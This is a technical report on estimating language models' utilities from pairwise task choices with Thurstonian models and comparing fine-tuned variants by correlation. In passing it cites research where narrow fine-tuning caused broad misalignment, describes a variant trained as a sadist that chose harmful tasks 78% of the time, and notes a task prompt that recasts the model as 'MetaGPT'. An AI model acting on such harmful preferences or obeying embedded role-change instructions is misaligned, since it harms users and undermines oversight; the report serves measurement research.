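# Estimating language models' utilities from pairwise choices and comparing fine-tuned models by correlation

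## Preferences, utilities and fine-tuned variants: the background

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of it. Developers usually train the model further, to answer questions helpfully or to refuse dangerous requests, and other people then train it again for their own purposes. Each round of training can change which tasks the model picks when it has a choice. To measure this change, researchers ask a model many times which of two tasks it would rather do, and use the answers to calculate a number for each task, called its utility. They then ask a second model the same questions and use the correlation between the two sets of utilities to measure how similar the models' preferences are.

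Suppose someone trains a model to be sarcastic and wants to know what else changed. A test of sarcasm would show whether the training worked, but not whether the model now avoids long proofs or has become more willing to help with fraud. There is some evidence that such side effects occur. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jan Betley and others in which training on narrow tasks led to broad misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour well outside the subject of the training. Utilities over a wide range of tasks can reveal such side effects, provided the range includes the tasks they affect.

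### Fine-tuned variants and prompted personas

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights, usually with far less data than the original training used. The result is a fine-tuned variant of the starting model.

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper and very common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might train two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W, usually with a scaling constant on BA. B and A form the LoRA adapter and together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of what W holds. One can keep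 the adapter as a separate file or add it permanently to W, which gives a merged model of the original size. The adapter's size is a poor guide to how far the model's preferences will move, because BA has the same dimensions as W and can change every entry of it.

To prompt a model with a persona, a researcher puts a description of a character before the question, which leaves the weights unchanged. The model answers in that character as long as the description stays in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues used paragraph-long descriptions of personas including a mathematician, a strategist and an evil character. Some of these descriptions nearly specify the answers. The mathematician is described as someone who would always rather solve one hard problem than write a thousand words of prose, so it would be unsurprising if the model picked the hard problem. A fine-tuned variant gets no such description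 when it chooses, so any change in its choices comes from the weights.

### From choices to numbers

In this field, a preference is a pattern in a model's choices. The model prefers task x to task y if it picks x over y, or picks x more often over many repetitions. This definition leaves open whether the model wants x, or wants anything at all. Even a sorting program that always puts the shorter text first has perfectly consistent preferences in this sense.

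Mazeika, Yin and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of measurement on language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They distinguish revealed preferences, which a researcher infers from what someone chooses, from stated preferences, which a researcher gets by asking. They mostly measured stated preferences, using a forced choice, which is a question that offers two options and requires the model to pick one. They described two states of the world, labeled A and B, and told the model to reply with one letter only. Gilg and colleagues moved somewhat closer to revealed preferences by having the model choose which of two tasks to complete.

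Decision theory gives two conditions for representing a model's choices with a utility function, which assigns each task a number so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y. Completeness requires that for any two tasks the model prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a model which prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Where ties occur, indifference must be transitive too. If both conditions hold and there are no ties, we can set each task's utility to the number of other tasks it beats. If x beats y, then by transitivity x beats everything that y beats, as well as y itself, so x has the higher count. No utility function can represent a cycle. If a model prefers the proof to the poem, the poem to the contract and the contract to the proof, the proof would need a higher number than itself.

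Utilities of this kind only rank the options. Four tasks with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 could as well have 100, 2, 1 and 0, because both lists describe the same choices. This is a problem for comparing models, since a correlation depends on the spacing between the numbers. The model's inconsistency can be used to estimate that spacing. If each question is asked a hundred times, a model may pick the proof over the poem 95 times and the poem over the contract only 55 times, and it seems reasonable to place the first pair further apart than the second. A Thurstonian model makes this precise by treating each option's appeal as a normal random variable, with the higher draw winning the choice. An option's utility is then its average appeal. The spacing between these utilities is meaningful, but their zero and unit are still arbitrary.

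### Correlating two lists of utilities

The Pearson correlation r measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when one plots them against each other. With x and y for the two lists, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The correlation ranges from −1, where the second list falls in exact proportion as the first rises, through 0, where the lists have no linear relation, to 1. Here are invented utilities for a starting model and two fine-tuned variants on five tasks.

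| Task | Starting model | Variant P | Variant Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Write a limerick | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Summarise a contract | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan a dinner | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Write a phishing email | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Variant P swaps the top two tasks. Its list and the starting model's both average zero, so the numerator is just the sum of the products, which is 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9. The squares sum to 10 in each list, so r = 9/10 = 0.90. Variant Q keeps the first four tasks in the same positions relative to one another but moves the phishing email from the bottom to a tie for the top. Its average is 0.8, the numerator is 2.0, and the squared deviations sum to 10 for the starting model and 6.8 for Q, so r = 2/√68, or about 0.24. Moving one task out of five caused this drop, but the same move in a list of a thousand tasks would barely change r, which suggests how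 much the correlation depends on the task set.

Multiplying all of variant P's utilities by two and adding five leaves r at 0.90. This makes r suitable for comparing utilities, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Mazeika and colleagues instead compared models by cosine similarity, which has the same formula but does not subtract the averages. The cosine similarity between the starting model and variant Q is 0.20, but adding five to every utility in both lists raises it to 0.96 without changing any choice. The two measures agree when both lists average zero, so the difference matters only if the fitting procedure does not set the average to zero, but it is a good reason to check which measure a paper used.

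### From lifted weights to language models

The statistical idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone noted that an observer who compares the same two weights several times does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the observer's inner response to each weight fluctuates. The most frequent response fixes the weight's place on a psychological scale, and the spread of the responses, which he named the discriminal dispersion, corresponds to what this report calls choice noise. The law does not depend on what the response consists of, so Thurstone let readers think of it as "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical." He defined the scale so that the responses to each weight are normally distributed on it, and did not claim to have discovered that distribution in the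 observer.

Thurstone had in mind a single observer who judges every pair many times and may never answer "equal". A language model suits this forced-choice task rather well, since a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times without it retaining the last answer. With n specimens there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each giving one observed proportion. The most general version Thurstone considered solvable has 2n − 1 unknowns, so it needs at least five specimens, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. More assumptions make the problem easier. The simplest version, Case V, assumes the same dispersion for every specimen, and Thurstone recommended it only for rather coarse work.

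Thurstone's law does not require stimuli that can be physically measured, such as weights. He had already considered applying it to handwriting and children's drawings, and he soon turned to preferences. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he described that experiment as "a rather severe test" of the law. Looking back on his psychophysical papers in *The Measurement of Value*, he singled out the law's independence of any physical measurement. He called its unit "frankly subjective", yet the method allows formal checks of internal consistency. Both properties are necessary for placing items as different as limericks and contracts on one scale.

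Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that the usual way of solving Case V gives a least-squares estimate of the positions on the scale. He also showed that the responses to two specimens need not be independent, as long as every pair has the same correlation. In a second part, he examined what happens when one specimen has an unusual dispersion. Case V then misplaces that specimen but spaces all the others correctly, so the error matters little unless the misplaced specimen is the task a researcher cares about.

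Economists adopted the mathematics but interpreted it differently. For psychologists such as Thurstone, choice itself is probabilistic. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that McFadden instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. Both versions are called random utility models. In a 2002 article in Access Magazine, McFadden recalled using his version to forecast ridership on BART, the Bay Area's new rail system, before it opened. Official forecasts gave BART about 15% of work trips. His team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that they were to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and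 their use of buses once the trains ran. A utility model can predict well overall even when parts of it are wrong, and there is no reason to think this is different for utility models of language models.

Both interpretations of the randomness partly apply to a language model. The model usually samples its answer from a probability distribution, so some of the noise comes from the chooser itself. Some also comes from the wording of the question and the order of the options, which the researcher varies and averages over.

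Mazeika and colleagues released their paper in February 2025 and later presented it at NeurIPS 2025. In their study, 23 language models had to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to each model's answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) applied the same approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, asking ten questions about each of the 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, and found that 99.78% of triples were transitive. The scenarios included one that embodied each teaching principle and one that contradicted it, so many of the comparisons may have been easy.

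People disagree about what this orderliness means. Mazeika and colleagues take it as evidence that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Gilg and colleagues write more cautiously that models have preferences "in some sense", and state that their experiments do not test consciousness or welfare. The sorting program above would pass any test of transitivity, so the absence of cycles cannot settle the question alone. Two models can still be compared without settling it, as long as their choices are regular enough to fit utilities to.

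### The procedure in outline

To compare a fine-tuned variant with its starting model, a researcher chooses a set of tasks and repeatedly asks both models to choose between pairs of them, with each task sometimes listed first and sometimes second. The researcher then fits a Thurstonian model to each model's choices, which gives two utility vectors, lists of utilities for the same tasks in the same order. Before comparing the vectors, the researcher checks whether the utilities predict choices left out of the fitting and whether a new round of questions gives similar utilities. The Pearson correlation between the two vectors is the utility correlation. Interpreting it is often the hardest step, because a low value can come from the fine-tuning, from noise in either vector, or from a task set that consists largely of tasks the fine-tuning affected.

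## Asking a model to choose between two tasks

A pairwise question consists of an instruction, two items in some order, and a rule for turning the reply into a vote. Researchers design each part differently, and some designs can make two models look more or less alike than they are.

### Two templates

Mazeika and colleagues ask a model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and have it answer with one letter. This format works for anything that can be described in a sentence, including events no model could cause, such as an asteroid impact. It measures which description the model picks when asked for its preference, and the choice has no consequences.

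*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of Gilg and colleagues' project, gives the wording they used for task choices: "You will be given two tasks. Choose one and complete it." The model must begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then do that task. This template doesn't mention preference. It measures which task the model does when it can do only one, so the result can depend on a task's length and difficulty, and on any training to refuse it. A commenter on the write-up suggested that a model may choose a task in much the same way as it produces any other text. If so, it might choose a task because that task is easier to continue from. The utilities would still summarise the choices correctly, but "liking" would be a poor word for what they measure.

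The two templates can involve the same task. One of the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used is spending an hour on an essay about Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. In their template the model only has to name the letter next to that outcome, whereas in the other it would have to write the essay. The essay may rank differently under the two templates, so a comparison of fine-tuned variants should use one template throughout. Either kind of choice may not predict how the model behaves in other settings.

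Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less, at least for some models. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini while varying the question's language (seven languages), punctuation, spelling, phrasing, and option labels, such as Red and Blue in place of A and B. They also placed the question after long stretches of software engineering text. They report high correlations between the resulting utility vectors. Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, on 200 tasks with and without the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", and the two sets of utilities correlated at 0.975.

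These checks cover few models, and none of the models above is a fine-tuned variant. Gilg and colleagues also cite a warning by Ariba Khan and others that the question's format substantially affects what gets measured. It is safest to give both models exactly the same text, including any system prompt, and to repeat part of the measurement with a second wording.

### Where the items come from

Some of the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used concern the model's own situation ("You become a fry cook at McDonald's"), some are gifts of money or goods, and others are public events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. These short items are easy to read and compare, but many have little to do with the work a language model does.

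Gilg and colleagues took 6,000 real prompts from five public collections, using only the request itself and discarding any model answer:

| Collection | What it contains | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Requests that people typed into ChatGPT | 25% |
| Alpaca | Short instructions and questions | 25% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 25% |
| STRESS-TEST | Requests that set one value against another | 15% |
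| BailBench | Harmful requests that tend to provoke refusal | 10% |

The shares come from the 4,000 tasks that the researchers used to train their predictor of utilities. The researchers chose these shares, which don't measure what models are asked to do in practice. The choice matters because the correlation depends on the task set.

Real prompts, unlike one-sentence outcomes, can contain their own instructions. One of the tasks that Gemma ranked highest begins with a statement that the model is now "MetaGPT" and has a job to do. When a prompt like this is one of the two options, the model may follow its instructions instead of comparing the tasks, which would count as choosing that task.

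Other studies have used narrower pools. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities separately for four subjects, each with 136 to 168 options. Three of the subjects were lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth was political policies. Because of the separate fits, utilities cannot be compared across subjects. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used a fixed set of 500 items to study how fine-tuning affects preferences.

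### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick the first or second option regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever of the two was option A. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both orders, so position determined its answer only when the options were close in value. The direction of the bias differs between models. In a sample of pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B".

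Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference, in which a model that isn't allowed to answer "equal" always picks the same letter. As support, they show that utilities predict held-out choices markedly better when they average over both orders. This is a good reason to average, but it is weaker evidence for their interpretation, because a model with a small constant bias towards the first option would behave the same way. It would pick the first option when the two are close in utility and the one with higher utility when they are far apart, and averaging would improve its fit too.

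The constant pull is easy to write down. Let d be the utility of x minus the utility of y, measured in units of the noise in a single comparison, and let b be the advantage of being first. Φ(z) stands for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Then:

P(model picks x when x is first) = Φ(d + b)

P(model picks x when x is second) = Φ(d − b)

If d is zero, the two probabilities average one half, as they should for two equally attractive tasks. If d is 0.5 and b is 1, they are 93% and 31%, which average 62%, whereas a model with no bias would pick x 69% of the time. Averaging therefore still identifies the preferred task but understates how strongly the model prefers it. A researcher can avoid most of this error by keeping the two orders separate in the data and estimating b along with the utilities.

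#### Both orders or a random order

Mazeika and colleagues, and Zhou and Ackerman, put every sampled pair to the model in both orders. When measuring utilities, Gilg and colleagues instead used one randomly chosen order for each pair, so the same number of questions covered twice as many pairs. Random assignment removes the order bias only on average. The earlier write-up reports about 15 comparisons per task. At that number, about 30% of tasks would come first at most five times or at least ten times, and their estimated utilities would be slightly too low or too high as a result.

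If a researcher comparing two models draws new random orders for each, the leftover bias acts as noise and lowers the correlation. If both models get the same orders, for example because the program uses the same random seed, the same tasks get the bonus in both vectors and the correlation goes up. Asking about each pair in both orders avoids both effects.

It also helps to record the order of the tasks in every question, because a model that picks at random and one that always picks "A" both average 50% across the two orders. The earlier write-up selected pairs in which the model chose one task between 20% and 80% of the time overall. According to a footnote, these include pairs where the model always takes the first task.

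Changing the labels is unlikely to cure the bias. Gilg and colleagues copied Gemma's internal activity at the end of the question from one prompt into another with the tasks in the opposite order, which reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, copying still reversed the choice about 31% of the time, so part of the copied activity seems to encode which slot to pick, regardless of the task in it. With the original tasks but labels changed from A and B to 1 and 2, the choice still reversed about 75% of the time. These results suggest that the slot matters more than its label. They don't by themselves show a bias, since any model has to turn its preferred task into a slot before it can answer.

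#### What goes wrong with a fixed order

Suppose a researcher numbers n tasks and always puts the lower number first. Task 1 is then first in all its comparisons and task n is always second. If we take a task's utility to be its average margin over all the tasks, the bias adds this amount to the utility of task k:

b(n + 1 − 2k)/n

For five tasks and b = 1, the additions are 0.8, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.8. Every model with the same bias gets the same additions, whatever its preferences. More data will not reduce this error, because it comes from the design rather than chance.

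The effect on the correlation can be large. With many tasks, the additions have a variance of about b²/3. Take two models whose true utilities have variance V and are unrelated to each other and to the numbering. The correlation between their measured utilities is then:

r = (b²/3) / (V + b²/3)

If V and b are both 1, r is 0.25. With this bias, a model picks the first of two evenly matched options 84% of the time. If V stays at 1 and b is 2, the model picks the first option 98% of the time and r is 0.57, although the models have no preferences in common. If two models lean toward opposite positions, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do, the bias would shift their estimated utilities in opposite directions and make them seem to disagree.

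Variants of one starting model will often inherit the same position bias, so the main danger of a fixed order is that it hides real differences between them. Fine-tuning can also make position more important without changing the bias. Nutter and colleagues measured decisiveness, which is how far a model's choice probabilities lie from one half on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Training the finished Qwen3-14B chat model on invented documents lowered its decisiveness from 65.3 to 33.4. When preferences are weaker, more pairs are close, and a position bias that rarely affected the starting model's choices could then determine many of the variant's.

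### Sampled answers and token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one token according to these probabilities. A researcher can therefore ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly.

Mazeika and colleagues mostly estimated probabilities by sampling ten answers to each prompt. This gives a rough estimate, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if the true probability is 50%. Sampling is even less informative about strong preferences. A model that picks x 98% of the time will pick it in all ten answers about 82% of the time, so ten answers usually cannot distinguish it from a model that picks x 99.9% of the time. Reading the model's output probabilities distinguishes the two in a single pass.

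Nutter and colleagues used token probabilities to test a model's beliefs. They had the model complete "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings, averaging over several phrasings. The same method works for a question that accepts only "A" or "B", if the researcher can see the probabilities. Anyone with the weights can, but the company behind a closed model may not disclose them. Position bias affects the probabilities as much as the samples, so the researcher still has to present the two tasks in both orders.

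Sampled answers and token probabilities should agree, apart from sampling error, when the model replies with one letter at the default settings, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose "A" has a probability of 6%, "B" has 2%, and the opening words of a refusal have most of the rest. Dividing by the total for the two letters gives A 75%, even though the model would rarely choose either task. In the template where the model completes the task, the choice comes after the word "Task", so the researcher has to write that word for the model before reading the next probability, which may suppress a refusal. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning, so the researcher still has to sample the reasoning many times.

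#### Why temperature mostly rescales utilities

Temperature is a setting T that divides the scores before the software converts them into probabilities. Leaving aside all tokens except A and B, and calling their scores s(A) and s(B):

log[ P(A) / P(B) ] = ( s(A) − s(B) ) / T

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds for every pair. If the model chooses A 88% of the time at T = 1, it chooses A 73% of the time at T = 2 and 98% of the time at T = 0.5. If log-odds are proportional to differences in utility, every utility shrinks or grows by the same factor, which doesn't change the Pearson correlation. This is only approximately true for a Thurstonian model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve, but the two curves have similar shapes. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between a model's utilities at different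 temperatures, for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The number of samples made more difference for GPT-4o.

The argument fails at a temperature of zero, where the model always gives the answer with the higher score. Zhou and Ackerman used this setting and said it matched the original utility-engineering protocol, although Mazeika and colleagues report a temperature of 1.0 for most of their experiments. At zero, a pair asked in both orders can end only 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2, so weak and strong preferences can give the same result. Information about the spacing of the utilities then has to come from ties and from inconsistencies across pairs. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities still predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, but this mostly tests the order of the utilities, not their spacing.

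Fine-tuning can have an effect similar to raising the temperature. If it halved the log-odds of every choice, decisiveness would fall, but the ranking of the tasks would stay the same, and so would the utility correlation, apart from extra noise. So we can't tell from the drop that Nutter and colleagues found alone whether the model's ranking changed. They also treat a loss of consistency as separate from a change in the model's preferences.

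### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some replies don't state a choice. The model may refuse because one or both tasks are harmful, say that it has no preferences, or start on a task without naming it. A variant trained to be sarcastic might make a remark before answering, so a program that looks for "Task A:" at the start would miss its choice. Such failures can be rare, and in one experiment on Gemma, Gilg and colleagues excluded only 0.7% of cases because they could not parse the response. A second language model can often work out which task the reply attempts, so most formatting failures can be fixed.

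Refusals are a harder problem because they concentrate on certain tasks. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, 34% on security and legal topics, and 26% on attempts to manipulate a model. According to the write-up, these refusals "probably throw off" the utilities. The evidence for this is indirect. A predictor of utilities did better on safety-related topics when it was trained without them, which would make sense if their utilities were too noisy to learn from.

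Gilg and colleagues also mention refusals as a source of noise in a variant of Qwen-3.5-122B that they fine-tuned to be a sadist. That variant picked the harmful task 78% of the time and refused only 4%, so refusals seem unlikely to explain much of its noise unless they were far more common during the utility measurement.

#### Dropping refusals or splitting the vote

The simplest rule is to drop refusals and fit the utilities to the remaining answers. Asking again until the model chooses has the same effect but takes more queries. Either way, a pair of harmful tasks can end up with few usable answers relative to the number of queries. If the model refuses nine times out of ten and picks x once, the data contain a single win for x. Harmful tasks will then have many recorded losses to harmless tasks but few results against one another, so their relative order is poorly determined.

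Zhou and Ackerman kept such replies and gave half a vote to each option. In the example above, x would win by 5.5 votes to 4.5. This treats a refusal as indifference, which seems reasonable for their items, since a model that refuses to choose between saving people of two religions may well be declining to rank them. It is much less reasonable for a choice between a limerick and a phishing email, where a refusal is probably due to the phishing email.

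The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model refuses with probability q and, when it answers, picks x with probability p. Dropping refusals estimates p. Half votes estimate:

(1 − q)p + q/2 = ½ + (1 − q)(p − ½)

The margin over one half is multiplied by 1 − q. With q = 0.35 and p = 0.95, the recorded share for x is 79%, and the fitted distance between the two tasks falls from 1.64 to 0.82. A harmful task therefore moves closer to the harmless ones as the model refuses it more often.

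A third rule counts a refusal as a choice against the harmful task. This works for pairs with one harmful and one harmless task, but the researcher has to decide beforehand which tasks are harmful, and the rule can't be used to score a refusal when both are.

#### When two variants refuse at different rates

Suppose a starting model and its variant make the same choices when they answer, and both choose the story over either harmful task 95% of the time. The variant never refuses. The starting model refuses 10% of the time when the phishing email is one of the options and 90% of the time when the forged prescription is. Each task's utility is measured relative to the story's.

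| Task | Variant, no refusals | Starting model's refusal rate | Starting model, half votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Write a story | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Format a table | −0.50 | 0% | −0.50 |
| Write a phishing email | −1.64 | 10% | −1.31 |
| Forge a prescription | −1.64 | 90% | −0.11 |

With half votes, the forged prescription ranks above formatting a table in the starting model, even though the model refuses it more than any other task. The correlation between the two models is 0.73. If the researcher drops the refusals, the two vectors are the same and the correlation is 1, apart from noise. That correlation doesn't show that fine-tuning has removed nearly all of the model's resistance to forging prescriptions, which may be its most important effect.

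A correlation based on the remaining answers describes only the cases in which the models made a choice. To describe a change in willingness as well, a researcher should publish each model's refusal rate for each type of task beside the correlation. Calculating the correlation under both rules for handling refusals requires no new questions, and a large gap between the two results shows that the comparison depends heavily on which rule is used.

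## Recovering utilities from choices with a Thurstonian model

Once a researcher has decided how to score refusals and unreadable replies, the data are a table of how often the language model picked each task over each of the others. To estimate utilities from this table, the researcher assumes a mechanism that produces the choices, then finds the utilities that make the observed counts most probable.

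### From random appeal to choice probabilities

In a Thurstonian model, the appeal U(x) of each task x varies normally from choice to choice. Its mean μ(x) is the task's utility and its standard deviation σ(x) is the choice noise:

U(x) ~ N(μ(x), σ(x)²)

Given a choice between x and y, the model picks x if U(x) − U(y) is positive. If the two appeals are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ(x)² + σ(y)². The variances add even though we subtract the appeals, because a fluctuation in either appeal changes the difference.

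If we subtract the mean from the difference and divide by its standard deviation, we get a standard normal variable. The chance that the original difference is above zero is then a value of Φ, the standard normal distribution function:

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Mazeika and colleagues use this form of the formula. Suppose x has utility 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.6, and y has utility 0 and noise with standard deviation 0.8. The variances add up to 1, so the model picks x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both standard deviations double, the utilities don't change, but the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

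Assuming that the noises are independent restricts the model. Two mathematics problems might both become more appealing when the question is worded a certain way, and the language model's choices between them would then be steadier than the formula predicts. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) gives the version with a correlation ρ, which lowers the variance of the difference by 2ρσ(x)σ(y). But pairwise choices don't provide enough information to estimate a separate correlation for every pair. Four tasks have four utilities, four noises and six correlations, which makes fourteen unknowns, but their six pairs give only six observed proportions. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, describes the general version as over-parametrised and lists several restrictions that statisticians have tried. The simplest is to set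 every correlation to zero.

### One level of noise for every task

A further simplification is to give every task the same σ. The square root becomes σ√2, and the formula becomes:

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / (σ√2) )

Utilities have no natural unit, so the researcher can set σ to any convenient value. With σ² = ½, the denominator is 1 and the probability is Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)), the form used in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. With σ = 1, it is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√2). Tsukida and Gupta mention both and prefer σ² = ½ because it simplifies the equations.

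The two conventions fit any data equally well, since setting σ = 1 instead of σ² = ½ just makes every utility √2 times as large. But the difference matters when comparing utilities across papers. A utility gap of 1 means that the model picks the higher-utility option 84% of the time if σ² = ½, but only 76% of the time if σ = 1. The meaning of σ also varies. In *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025), σ stands for the noise in the difference between two options, so setting it to 1 gives Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)), the same formula as the σ² = ½ convention.

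### A worked example with three tasks

Suppose a language model picks task A over B 84% of the time, B over C 69% of the time, and A over C 93% of the time. With σ² = ½, we can find the utility gap for each pair on its own by inverting the formula. The gap is the normal quantile of the observed share, which is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. The gaps are 0.994 for A over B, 0.496 for B over C and 1.476 for A over C.

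If the tasks lie on one scale, the gap from A to C should equal the other two gaps combined. They add up to 1.490, which is slightly too much, so no set of utilities reproduces all three quantiles exactly. Least squares looks for the utilities that minimise the sum of the squared errors in the gaps. When every pair has a quantile and the utilities average zero, the solution is to average each task's margins over all the tasks, counting zero for its margin over itself:

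μ(A) = (0 + 0.994 + 1.476)/3 = 0.82

μ(B) = (−0.994 + 0 + 0.496)/3 = −0.17

μ(C) = (−1.476 − 0.496 + 0)/3 = −0.66

Putting these utilities back into the formula gives predictions to compare with the data.

| Pair | Observed share | Quantile | Fitted gap | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 84% | 0.994 | 0.990 | 83.9% |
| B over C | 69% | 0.496 | 0.491 | 68.8% |
| A over C | 93% | 1.476 | 1.481 | 93.1% |

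The fit is good, which wasn't guaranteed, because two free utility gaps have to account for three proportions. Suppose instead that the language model picked A over C only 60% of the time. The majority choices would still be transitive, with A above B and B above C, and a ranking would describe them perfectly. But the least-squares utilities would predict 72%, 53% and 75% instead of the observed 84%, 69% and 60%. A Thurstonian model with equal noise requires more than transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C.

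### Maximising the likelihood

Least squares gives a quantile based on ten answers the same weight as one based on a thousand. It also fails when the model always picks the same task from a pair, because the quantile of 100% is infinite. Most researchers therefore use maximum likelihood, as Gilg and colleagues did.

Write w(x,y) for the number of times the model picked x over y. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per answer. Its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to work with:

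L(μ) = Σ over pairs [ w(x,y) · ln Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)) + w(y,x) · ln Φ(μ(y) − μ(x)) ]

The utilities with the highest L are the maximum-likelihood estimates. With three or more tasks there is generally no formula for them, so a computer starts from a guess and improves it step by step. It needs to know how L changes when a utility moves. For a pair with fitted gap d = μ(x) − μ(y) and n answers, the slope of L as μ(x) rises is:

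[ w(x,y) − n·Φ(d) ] · φ(d) / [ Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d)) ]

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. The first bracket is the number of times x won minus the number expected under the current utilities, and the rest is a positive weight. Each task's utility therefore rises while the task has won more often than expected and falls while it has won less often.

In the three-task example, each pair has 100 answers. If all utilities start at zero, every predicted share is 50%, and the slope for each task is proportional to its wins minus its losses. This difference is +154 for A, −30 for B and −124 for C, so the first step puts the tasks in the right order. Repeated steps raise L from −207.9 at the start to about −131.2, where the slopes are zero. The resulting utilities are 0.82, −0.17 and −0.66. They match the least-squares utilities to two decimals because the proportions were almost consistent.

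When σ is fixed, this climb can't get stuck on a lower peak. Tsukida and Gupta prove that ln Φ is concave, meaning that its graph only bends downwards. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so any peak of L is the highest one. The two methods give different results on harder data. In simulations with ten options and 25 judgments of each pair, Tsukida and Gupta found that least squares got worse as the true utilities moved further apart, while maximum likelihood did better.

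### What the choices leave undetermined

Only differences between utilities enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every μ changes no probability. Multiplying every μ and every σ by the same positive number also changes no probability, because that number cancels from the numerator and denominator. The data therefore determine the utilities only up to a shift and a change of unit. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) points out that the utilities can be shifted this way whenever appeal is a fixed strength plus random noise of the same kind for every option, whether or not the noise is normal.

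To get a single answer, the researcher has to fix the zero and the unit. Setting the average utility to zero fixes the zero. To fix the unit, the researcher can either fix σ, as above, or rescale the utilities to have a standard deviation of 1 across tasks and let σ take whatever value results. Gilg and colleagues standardised each persona's utilities in this second way before comparing personas topic by topic, because the raw units of separate fits may differ. A Pearson correlation doesn't need this step because shifting the utilities or changing their unit doesn't affect it.

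The choice of unit determines whether a loss of decisiveness appears in μ or in σ. If fine-tuning halves every utility gap between tasks relative to the noise, a fit with fixed σ gives utilities half as far apart. A fit with standardised utilities gives the same μ as before and a σ twice as large, so comparing only the standardised utilities would miss the change.

Decisiveness avoids the problem because it depends only on probabilities. Nutter and colleagues calculate it as the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of items, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. In the three-task example, it is about 64 on their scale from 0 to 100, and halving the gaps lowers it to 37.

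### How noise turns a ranking into distances

In the fitted example, the utility gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, which a ranking could not show. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change this ratio, so it reflects the model's choices, given the assumed noise.

The condition matters because we observe the share of choices for each option, and the assumed shape of the noise determines how that share converts into a distance between their utilities. With normal noise, the utilities are 2.3 times as far apart when one option is chosen 99% of the time as when it is chosen 84% of the time. A different noise distribution would give a different ratio, and both distributions might fit the available data almost equally well.

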